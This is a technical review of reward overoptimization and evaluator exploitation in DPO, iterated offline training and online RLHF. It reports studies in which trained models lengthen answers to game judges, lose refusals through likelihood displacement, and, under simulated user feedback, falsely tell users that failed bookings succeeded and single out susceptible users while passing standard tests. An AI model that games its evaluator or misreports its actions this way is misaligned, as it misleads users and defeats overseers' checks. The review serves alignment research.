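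Park and colleagues then tested how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length explained almost none of the variance on the answers in the dataset, but 30–46% on the trained models' own answers. They conclude that the implicit reward, like a reward model in online training, gives misleading scores to unfamiliar text.

Some of that contrast would appear in any trained model, however. The implicit reward is a sum of per-token terms, and on text the model writes itself, each term is positive on average because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit reward even if training never favoured length, which makes the doubling in length stronger evidence than the contrast.

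As a remedy, Park and colleagues charge α points per token in the original objective and derive the loss again:

L = −log σ(gap between implicit rewards + α(length of winner − length of loser))

With α = 0.01, if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, length already accounts for one point of the gap when training begins. The pair's weight in the gradient therefore starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73. Training then relies more on pairs in which the winner is shorter.

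Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. The version with the length penalty kept improving for two passes. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, even though its answers were about half as long and the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Its KL divergence was less than 40% of ordinary DPO's.

The penalty removed a symptom of overoptimization but not its cause. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summarization, the models still got worse at high divergence, perhaps more than they did without it. Also, developers can only penalize traits they already know about.

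### Coverage and the missing restraint

Song and colleagues' requirement that the data cover every response is far stricter than it sounds. Coverage is global if some constant C bounds the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every possible model π, prompt x and response y. Since a model could put all its probability on any one response, the reference model π_ref would have to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens, so C would have to be at least that large, which makes any guarantee that depends on it useless in practice.

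For online training, they prove that local coverage is enough. This means the ratio has to be limited only for models within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, and the KL penalty can keep the trained model in that region.

Data coverage does not appear to fully explain why offline training lags behind online training. Tang and colleagues saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on the result, so the offline data covered exactly the same responses. The gap hardly narrowed on three of the four datasets, although offline training came close on the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons.

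They also tried offline training on better data, using pairs in which models that had finished online training wrote both responses and the gold model labelled them. This improved the original starting model only slightly. Responses close to what the starting model would write helped more, and lightly shuffling the online data did no harm. Something about the match between the responses and the model being trained matters beyond coverage.

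*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (June 2025) offers an explanation. Let ρ be the shift in the log-odds of the winner over the loser since training began. For small shifts, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

where β is again the KL coefficient. The middle term drives the winner up relative to the loser, and the last term restrains the change. If the current model wrote the responses, the gradient of ρ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term holds back the model as a whole. If the reference model wrote them, this is true only while the two models are still similar. Should a winner and a loser each lose 20 units of log-probability, ρ would be zero and the restraint would vanish, although the model had moved a long way.

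This fits the shuffling experiment. Shuffled data contain the right responses, but at most steps a different version of the model wrote them.

DPO also has a problem that unlimited data, correct labels and full coverage don't fix. Its derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds a compromise that depends on which responses the dataset compares most often.

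In their example, three responses have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the average score is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO matches the one-point gap between them by setting θ close to 1/β. With β = 2, the probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. The second response, which is the best, loses almost half its probability, and the average score falls to 1.88.

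Online training with the true scores would have made θ negative and raised the average. The example therefore shows that global coverage is not enough to make DPO work. It explains the measured declines less well, because Gopalan and colleagues' analysis is accurate for large KL coefficients, which keep a model near its reference, whereas the declines are worst with small ones. Nobody knows how often such a severe compromise arises in a model with billions of parameters.

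### Refusal training that made refusals rarer

These failures have mostly reduced quality so far, but the same mechanism can remove a safeguard. In the most direct demonstration, *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both responses refused or both complied.

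After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse, so the drop was not the result of trading safety for helpfulness.

The models already refused most requests, so both responses in the preference pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO made the preferred refusal more likely relative to the other, but both became less likely overall, and the lost probability shifted to responses that complied. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

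They reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. A model had to state whether it agreed with a claim, in one token, and DPO trained it on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the average low point of the preferred token's probability over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
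| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The displacement is harmless in the first row because the meaning stays the same. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

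This can happen because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents each token by a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves the internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way as that difference.

Suppose the first coordinate measures negation and the second emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1), which points slightly away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. A step of size 10 in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −12.4 and "Yes" by +2. A model that starts with 85% on "No", 5% on "Never" and 10% on "Yes" ends with about 13% on "No" and 87% on "Yes". The log-odds of "No" over "Never"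 have risen by 10.4, so the DPO loss has fallen as intended.

For full responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement before training. Let h_w be the sum of the model's internal states over the winner's tokens, and h_l the same sum for the loser. The score is

h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

and a high value means that the two responses are similar from the model's point of view. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the winners' probability fell. A simple count of differences in wording did not predict the fall.

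Computing the score takes only one pass of the data through the starting model. It identifies the harmful pairs before training, whereas inspections of OLMo 3's data failed to find the source of sycophancy. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO made refusals more common. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more, so filtering means discarding most of the dataset. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also kept refusals from falling, though it raised them less than filtering did.

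Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary preference training, because DPO often improves models on general requests. But in the refusal case, it caused harm without bad labels or responses from unfamiliar writers. The same conditions can recur in iterated offline training, where each round starts from a model that already refuses most unsafe requests.

Razin and colleagues did not train an online model for comparison. The same geometry could affect online training at first, but as compliant answers became more common, the model would generate some of them during training and the evaluator could give them low scores, which can't happen with a fixed set of pairs.

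### What the remedies fix

Some remedies limit how far the model can move to fit a single preference pair. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If z is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, DPO's implicit reward is β log z, while χPO uses β(z + log z). At β = 0.1, starting from z = 1, raising a response's implicit reward by one point takes a 22,000-fold increase in its probability under DPO but only a 9-fold increase under χPO.

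Among the earlier methods in the importance-sampling study, χPO was the only one that did not overoptimize at β = 0.01. It still can't settle the example with contradictory labels, because the gap is zero whenever the two rated responses have equal values of z, however small those values are. Its guarantee also assumes that the reference model generated the pairs.

IS-DPO, the importance-sampling method, multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' values of z, up to a limit. In the earlier DPO example, the gap was the same whether the winner gained 4 units of log-probability and the loser lost 6, or the winner lost 2 and the loser lost 12. IS-DPO gives the pair a weight of e^(−2), or 0.14, in the first case and e^(−14), less than one millionth, in the second. Pairs whose responses the model has become much less likely to produce therefore have little further effect on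 it.

In a summarization test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, most methods other than IS-DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data when β was small, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level at a much lower divergence. On the Anthropic dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's in 74% of comparisons, compared with 71% for DPO. The method works much like early stopping but needs no separate test set. However, it can't recover what the model has already lost, and it adds no information about responses outside the data.

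Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways that noise in individual labels can cause what they call reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by chance, and training makes it much more likely. In Type II, a good response loses by chance, and training removes something that the starting model did well. Such chance results are common, since under the Bradley-Terry model a response that scores one point below its rival still wins 27% of the time. For small examples of both types, they prove that DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO do substantially worse than the best available model with a probability of at least about 10%.

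Their method, POWER-DL, has one part for each kind of error. POWER looks for a model that does well even under the least favourable scores consistent with the data. In practice, it adds a term for imitating the winning responses, and it divides log-probabilities by length. The imitation term would settle the contradictory example, because each rated response won once and imitating both leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0). In their test case, POWER prevents Type I errors but not Type II.

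Dynamic labels deal with Type II. Each label starts at its recorded value and drifts towards the value that would leave the model unchanged. If a comparison appears often, the model learns the preference before the label has drifted far, but if it is rare, the label drifts first, so the model stays near its starting point.

The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. "Other" means that the pairs came from an existing dataset, and "own" that the starting model wrote them:

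| Method | HelpSteer2, other | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, other | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on pairs from existing datasets and about as well or slightly better on the model's own pairs, as the assumption behind its guarantee would suggest. POWER-DL came first in every column. But these are final scores from an AI judge and don't show whether quality would decline with longer training. The theory of dynamic labels also relies on some comparisons appearing more often than others, whereas in text data nearly every pair appears exactly once. Any distinction between common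 and rare must then come from similarities between pairs, which the proofs don't cover. And if an evaluator makes the same mistake consistently, the mistake will look like a well-supported preference.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra number to account for the part of its score that the model can't represent. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing which model is best. Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It answered 27.1% correctly after training with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues didn't plot quality against KL divergence, so AuxDPO's effect on overoptimization is unknown.

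Song and colleagues' HyPO addresses the missing constraint most directly, by measuring the KL divergence on fresh, unscored responses. On summarization, it achieved a higher win rate and lower divergence than DPO, but it requires sampling during training, which developers often choose DPO to avoid.

### Estimation error or evaluator exploitation

Several of these papers describe the decline as reward hacking or exploitation. Park and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues treat the implicit reward as what the model exploits. But the average implicit reward of a model's own responses is, by definition, β times its KL divergence from the reference model. It rises whenever the model drifts further from the reference, whether or not the drift improves its responses, so a high value is not evidence that training found a flaw to exploit.

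The experiment by Tang and colleagues is a better test because the gold model both labelled the offline pairs and scored the finished models. If offline training had exploited that evaluator, the scores should have kept improving. They got worse, so the damage was measurable with the same evaluator that supplied the labels. The summarization runs with importance sampling had the same design, and DPO's win rate also fell at low β according to the model that had labelled its data. Both declines are estimation error, because the trained models generalized badly from a limited number of comparisons and training did not search for the evaluator's mistakes.

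For safety, the difference matters most for detection. After offline training, a developer can ask the original evaluator to judge fresh responses and expect a fairly reliable answer about whether the model got worse, because a model that drifts through estimation error has no particular tendency to produce faults that its evaluator misses. After online training against the same evaluator, a high score may be the result of exploitation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answers had become more convincing to the kind of people who would check them.

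This advantage has limits. If a developer scores hundreds of checkpoints with the evaluator and keeps the best one, that selection is a weak search for the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator also can't reveal a bias that it consistently introduced into the labels. The developer also has to test the right prompts, since checking only helpfulness could have missed the collapse in refusals.

The difference also determines which remedy will work. A more accurate evaluator is harder to exploit, but it would have done little for Razin and colleagues' models, because training on a correct preference between two refusals can still make compliance more likely. Their training data needed pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer.

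## What happens when offline training is repeated or followed by online training

Many developers use an evaluator to build the dataset for offline training. They sample n responses to each prompt, score them all with the evaluator, and take the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe five samples as enough for large gains in practice, and used as many as 400. The training that follows is offline, but the developers have already searched the samples for responses that the evaluator scores highly.

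### Selecting the best of n samples

Consider again the false claim of having checked an answer, which the reference model makes in one response out of 10,000 and the evaluator scores above everything else. At least one of n samples contains the claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 1/10,000. Whenever one does, it becomes the winner. For a dataset with 60,000 prompts, this gives:

| Samples per prompt (n) | Responses scored | Prompts where the false claim wins | KL bound for the winners |
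|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120,000 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 960,000 | 96 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3,840,000 | 383 | 3.17 |

The last column limits how far the winners as a group can differ from what the reference model normally writes. To derive it, rank all possible responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which comes to

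log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising.

A model that always made the false claim would have a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, far more than even best-of-64 selection produces. A model that imitated the winners exactly would make the claim in 0.64% of its responses. DPO has no such limit when the claim wins every comparison with an honest answer.

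Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, compared selecting responses with training on them. They prepared a model whose better responses tended to contain a certain keyword. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each of 5,120 prompts and paired the best with the worst. When responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But because better responses tended to contain the keyword, it appeared only in the winner in 41% of pairs and only in the loser in 0.1%. Picking the best of 16 responses with a reward model fitted to those pairs raised the keyword's rate from 20% to 60%. DPO on the pairs raised it from 19% to about 100%, as did PPO.

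One offline round was therefore enough to make the habit universal. But the habit was common from the start, so this experiment doesn't show that selection finds rare errors.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a larger n need not make the winners worse. With the usual pairs, the best and worst of n samples, the trained models stopped improving or declined as n grew from 5 to 200, mostly because of the losers. When the loser was instead the worst of only five samples and the winner was still the best of all n, performance rose with n, at least up to a point. These results come from AlpacaEval, which would miss exploits that are rare or that also work on its AI judge.

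### Lucky answers in mathematics

A checking program that compares final answers makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, but some faulty solutions still get selected. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose the program accepts 2% of faulty solutions. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 2% of the accepted solutions are faulty. If it solves the problem only 2% of the time, nearly half are. Taking more samples per problem adds more of these hard problems to the accepted set, because the model needs many attempts to produce even one accepted solution to them.

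Human experts confirmed this pattern. They judged 28% of accepted solutions wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked only 13% as wrong in the hardest group, so a developer who relied on it would have badly underestimated the error rate.

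Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, with new samples in each round. With 16 samples per prompt, accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. Their own method samples two responses and, if both are wrong, shows the model the right answer and has it correct one of them. With this method, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 22.2%.

The decline with 16 samples is small, and other results in the same paper make exploitation an unlikely cause. When every method trained on 5,000 pairs, accuracy was practically the same for 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples. In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model found a response matching the false answer in 28% of cases with 16 samples and 4% with two. Yet the run that found more of these evaluator errors was more accurate after four rounds, at 19.1% compared with 12.7%, perhaps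 because the two-sample run had far fewer valid pairs to learn from.

### How repeated rounds compound selection

In iterated offline training, the next set of responses comes from a model that has already learned from the evaluator's choices. Even plain imitation of the winners then amplifies a rare exploit quickly. If the exploit always scores highest and each round copies the winners exactly, its share of responses after k rounds is

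1 − (1 − p)^(nᵏ)

For p = 1/10,000, this gives:

| After round | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 34% | more than 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Three rounds with 16 samples each have the same effect as choosing the best of 4,096 samples in a single round, but the evaluator scores only 48 responses per prompt. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, and real evaluators rarely prefer one exploit to every other response. Still, the example shows that choosing the training data for each round can act as a search for high-scoring responses, even if no training run samples any responses.

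With DPO, the choice of reference model adds a second way to compound errors. Developers often use the latest model as the reference for the next round. Each round then multiplies the odds of an overrated response again, and after k rounds with the same evaluator the optimum is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

If each of k rounds optimizes the same reward and uses the previous round's model as its reference, the final optimum is that of a single round with β divided by k. Three rounds at β = 0.3 therefore allow as much exploitation as one at β = 0.1, although the penalty in each round is three times as strong. If the original model remained the reference throughout, repeating the training would not change the optimum. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes the related point that the effects of noisy labels on one round's model carry over into the next round's objective.

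### Three rounds with a reward model

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw a bias grow over just three rounds of training. They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing responses. In the next two, the latest model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a reward model chose the better one. The latest model also served as the reference.

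The table compares win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against a version of GPT-4, before and after adjustment for length.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% |

After three rounds without a penalty, the average response was about 5,600 characters long, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The raw and adjusted rates were almost equal after one round but differed by 12 points after three. (The paper's text gives the adjusted rate itself as 12%, apparently by mistake.) On two other benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the model did worse after three rounds than after one.

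The model still improved on AlpacaEval, where its adjusted rate rose by 16 points between the first round and the third. It's unclear how much of the extra length came from exploiting the reward model. Park and colleagues' DPO models became far wordier than their data in a single round, so repeated rounds may have compounded the loss's own tendency to lengthen responses. Separating the two causes would require measuring how strongly the reward model favours length.

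### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The clearest case of exploitation through repeated rounds avoids this ambiguity because the researchers deliberately built the flaw into the evaluator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In some conversations, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and rated the assistant highly for giving it. In others, the booking system failed when the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the user could not see the error.

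Each round began with new conversations between the latest model and the users. The best-rated sixteenth of these served as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The model then trained on these examples for one pass with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Williams and colleagues call the whole procedure online, but the data were fixed within each round.

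The starting model had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage the harmful habits and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Both behaviours became more extreme as training continued. Most runs used 160 starting situations per environment in each round, so it didn't take an enormous number of ratings to produce these behaviours.

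Williams and colleagues next made only some of the users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from background notes about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the starting model's. In another version, half the users were susceptible, but nothing in the notes or opening messages distinguished them, so the model could identify them only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

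Filtering the training data helped only partly. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, which the judge often failed to flag. The filter had in effect become part of the evaluator, and the model learned to exploit its weaknesses too in later rounds. A developer who removed every bad example found in one round's data would not have anticipated the new behavior.

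All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some situations were unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails. The study shows that repeated rounds of offline training can exploit an evaluator severely, but it can't show whether they do so less than online training, because it didn't test a fully online method on the same users. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

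*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also reports harmful behaviour from imitating preferred responses. In simulated sales, elections and social media, models trained on an audience's choices became more persuasive and more prone to misaligned behaviour. A method that also learned from the audience's written comments had a similar effect on average.

### Continuing from the last model or starting again

A habit doesn't necessarily grow from round to round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran repeated rounds of DPO. They used no evaluator and always marked the latest model's response as preferred over the original model's.

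When each round continued from the previous round's model, the trait usually grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round started again from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. In the one exception, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, the trait grew but stopped after the second round. Repeated imitation without a contrast between responses rarely amplified a trait, doing so in only 12 of 270 runs in one set.

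The short length of the training runs is a more likely explanation for this difference than the DPO optimum. With β below 1 and unlimited data, both versions would amplify the trait in every round. But a short run moves a model only a limited distance, and these distances add up only if the next run continues from where the last one stopped. Restarting is therefore a useful precaution, but its benefit could shrink with longer training or more data.

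Repetition can reduce exploitation if every round brings new labels from a trustworthy judge. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO with small models. In each round, a larger "gold" reward model labelled new responses, and they trained a new reward model on the labels. The best version kept the labels from all earlier rounds and restarted each round from the model before preference training. In that version, the gap between the learned scores and the gold scores narrowed steadily. Most gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

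Restarting also mattered here. Models that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, even though the reward model had new labels to learn from.

Wolf and colleagues trained online within each round, but their reason for collecting new labels applies equally to offline rounds. The gold model did not share the learned reward model's errors, so it could correct them. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the users were the flawed evaluator, so every new round added ratings with the same flaw. Human raters who are fooled by confident wrong answers would also continue to be fooled in later rounds.

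These studies use different tasks and define harm differently, so they don't establish a single number of rounds after which exploitation begins. The length bias became severe after three rounds, the harmful advice appeared after "just a few", and an online policy that kept training showed overoptimization in both of its first two rounds. Sun and colleagues write that iterated offline training is much less likely than online training to exploit a reward model because it usually has fewer than ten rounds. That comparison may be right, but ten rounds are enough to cause serious damage.

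### Offline training as a stage before online training

Developers also use offline training to prepare models for online training. OLMo 3, for example, was trained with DPO and then online with a checking program. The online stage left the sycophancy from the DPO stage almost unchanged. Any protection that comes from not sampling new responses ends when the online stage begins.

The offline stage can still make exploitation easier or harder in the online stage, depending on what the model learned from the offline data. Suppose DPO raises the rate of the false claim from one response in 10,000 to one in 100. An online run with 512 responses per step would then produce about five examples in its first batch, instead of taking about 20 steps to produce the first. If DPO had lowered the rate to one in a million, the first example would take about 2,000 steps on average.

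Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stricter offline stage, with a higher β, led to more exploitation in later online training. It might be expected to lead to less, since a high β keeps the model close to text that the reward model can score accurately. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and exploitation by adding up how far the reward models' score rose above true performance over the run, after rescaling both. Exploitation came to 31, 43 and 146, in order of increasing β.

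They report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values are too few for a p-value that low. Three results can fall in six orders, so a perfect rising order would appear one time in six even if β had no effect. The correct p-value is 0.17, or 0.33 for a two-sided test, which also counts a perfect falling order.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, so that online training has fewer ways to improve and exploits the reward models instead. But before online training, the three models had nearly the same entropy, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are, at 0.81 to 0.82. They also state in a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but conclude the opposite in their appendix proof. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, lowering β made the optimal model's responses less varied,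 which is consistent with the proof.

Even the raw comparison is hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, the same β also set the strength of the penalty during the online stage, so it is unclear which stage caused the difference. Second, the rescaling divides each score by its starting value, which can produce enormous numbers when that value is close to zero. In the run with the lowest β, the difference between the rescaled scores reached about minus three million. The measure of exploitation ignores negative differences, so it leaves out this change, the largest in the data.

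*Pessimism's Paradox* therefore gives little reason to believe that strict offline training is harmful, but it doesn't show that such training is protective either. A fair test would use more values of β, repeat each run several times, and keep the online stage the same throughout.

### The loss, the fixed data or the number of evaluator queries

The difference in loss between offline and online training is the least convincing of several possible explanations for why offline training resists exploitation. One round of DPO made a keyword appear in every output. Models trained with KTO learned to deceive users over several rounds, and models trained to imitate the best-rated conversations learned much the same behavior. None of these losses prevented the model from learning what the evaluator overrated once the data contained enough of it.

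Making fewer evaluator queries helps, but less than one might expect. Best-of-64 selection on 60,000 prompts uses 3.84 million scores, more than seven times as many as the 1,000-step online run in the earlier example. Yet it finds only 383 of the false claims, while the online run encountered about 58,000. Conversely, in experiments by Williams and colleagues, users rated relatively few conversations in each round, and the model still learned to exploit those users.

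Fixed data protect best against exploitation of the evaluator when the evaluator never judges text from a model that has already learned from its judgments. One round of offline training meets this condition for any value of n. A second round on new samples from the trained model does not, and neither does an online stage with the same evaluator. A developer who needs several rounds can recover some of the protection by restarting from the original model each time or by using an evaluator with different weaknesses.

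Nobody has yet measured how quickly the protection fades as the rounds become more frequent. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses, but they tested ordinary tasks. Repeating their comparison with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, and with the same total number of scored responses in every run, would show how many refreshes it takes before models trained with DPO lie as often as those trained with GRPO did.

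## What offline training gives up on hard tasks

A fixed dataset limits the search for an evaluator's mistakes, but also for better answers. Evidence of this drawback comes from competitive programming. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems with test cases. For each problem in the test set, they sampled 1,000 programs, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, and submitted ten to hidden tests.

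| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

A program that runs test cases makes few mistakes, so bad labels can't explain DPO's result. The lack of search explains less than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. A model that merely failed to find better programs should have stayed near 15%, but the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through its data. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, not on programs it had written. DPO may have made both programs in each pair less likely, as it did with refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If so, the lack of search accounts for about seven points of the gap, and damage from DPO's loss function accounts for the other fifteen.

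PPO also needed careful tuning. On APPS, a second set of programming problems, PPO with batches of 64 cut the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. The share rose to 44.4% once Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages, enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the trained one. Iterated DPO reached 34.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

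DPO can also do worse than PPO at safety training. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on preferences that put safety above helpfulness. After PPO, 99.5% of its responses were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO. DPO reached 95.8% after they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the dataset and dropped every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. Four rounds of iterated DPO reached 99.9%. Both of these improved DPO models were much less helpful than the PPO model, according to a separate scoring model. A developer who picks DPO because it seems safer could therefore end up with a less safe model, at least without these extra steps.

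### Mathematics and open-ended requests

More recent experiments give a more believable estimate of how much performance is lost with offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained separately for mathematics and for ordinary requests. The table shows the mathematics models' accuracy on MATH500 and AMC23, two sets of competition-style problems. The last column shows the other models' scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

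| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7% | 28.8% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 35.1% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 31.4% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 32.9% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 33.6% | 54.3 |

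On all three benchmarks, offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement. In mathematics, training recovered the rest when the model that wrote the responses was refreshed once every 100 updates. The standard errors on AMC23 are about five points, so the order of the refreshed runs there means little. Ordinary requests needed more frequent refreshes. Training was unstable when refreshes came every 100 updates, perhaps because the run had only 1,000 prompts and went through them all in 32 updates.

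So most of the capability comes back well before training is fully online, though nobody knows whether exploitation comes back as quickly.

Online training can also reduce capability. When the reward model for ordinary requests was the only evaluator, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model already trained on mathematics fell further, from 58.7% to 33.3%. Mixing ordinary requests and mathematics in one run, each with its own evaluator, kept accuracy at 57.3% and raised the Arena-Hard score to 57.1.

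### Why fresh samples help

Part of the explanation is that a fixed dataset leaves out the hardest problems. If every sampled answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, DPO has no correct answer to use as the winner and GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the problem contributes nothing to training. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time. Eight samples will include a correct answer only about 8% of the time, so a fixed dataset will probably omit the problem permanently. If training on easier problems raises the model's success rate to 10%, eight new samples will include a correct answer 57% of the time, and an online run can begin to use the problem for training.

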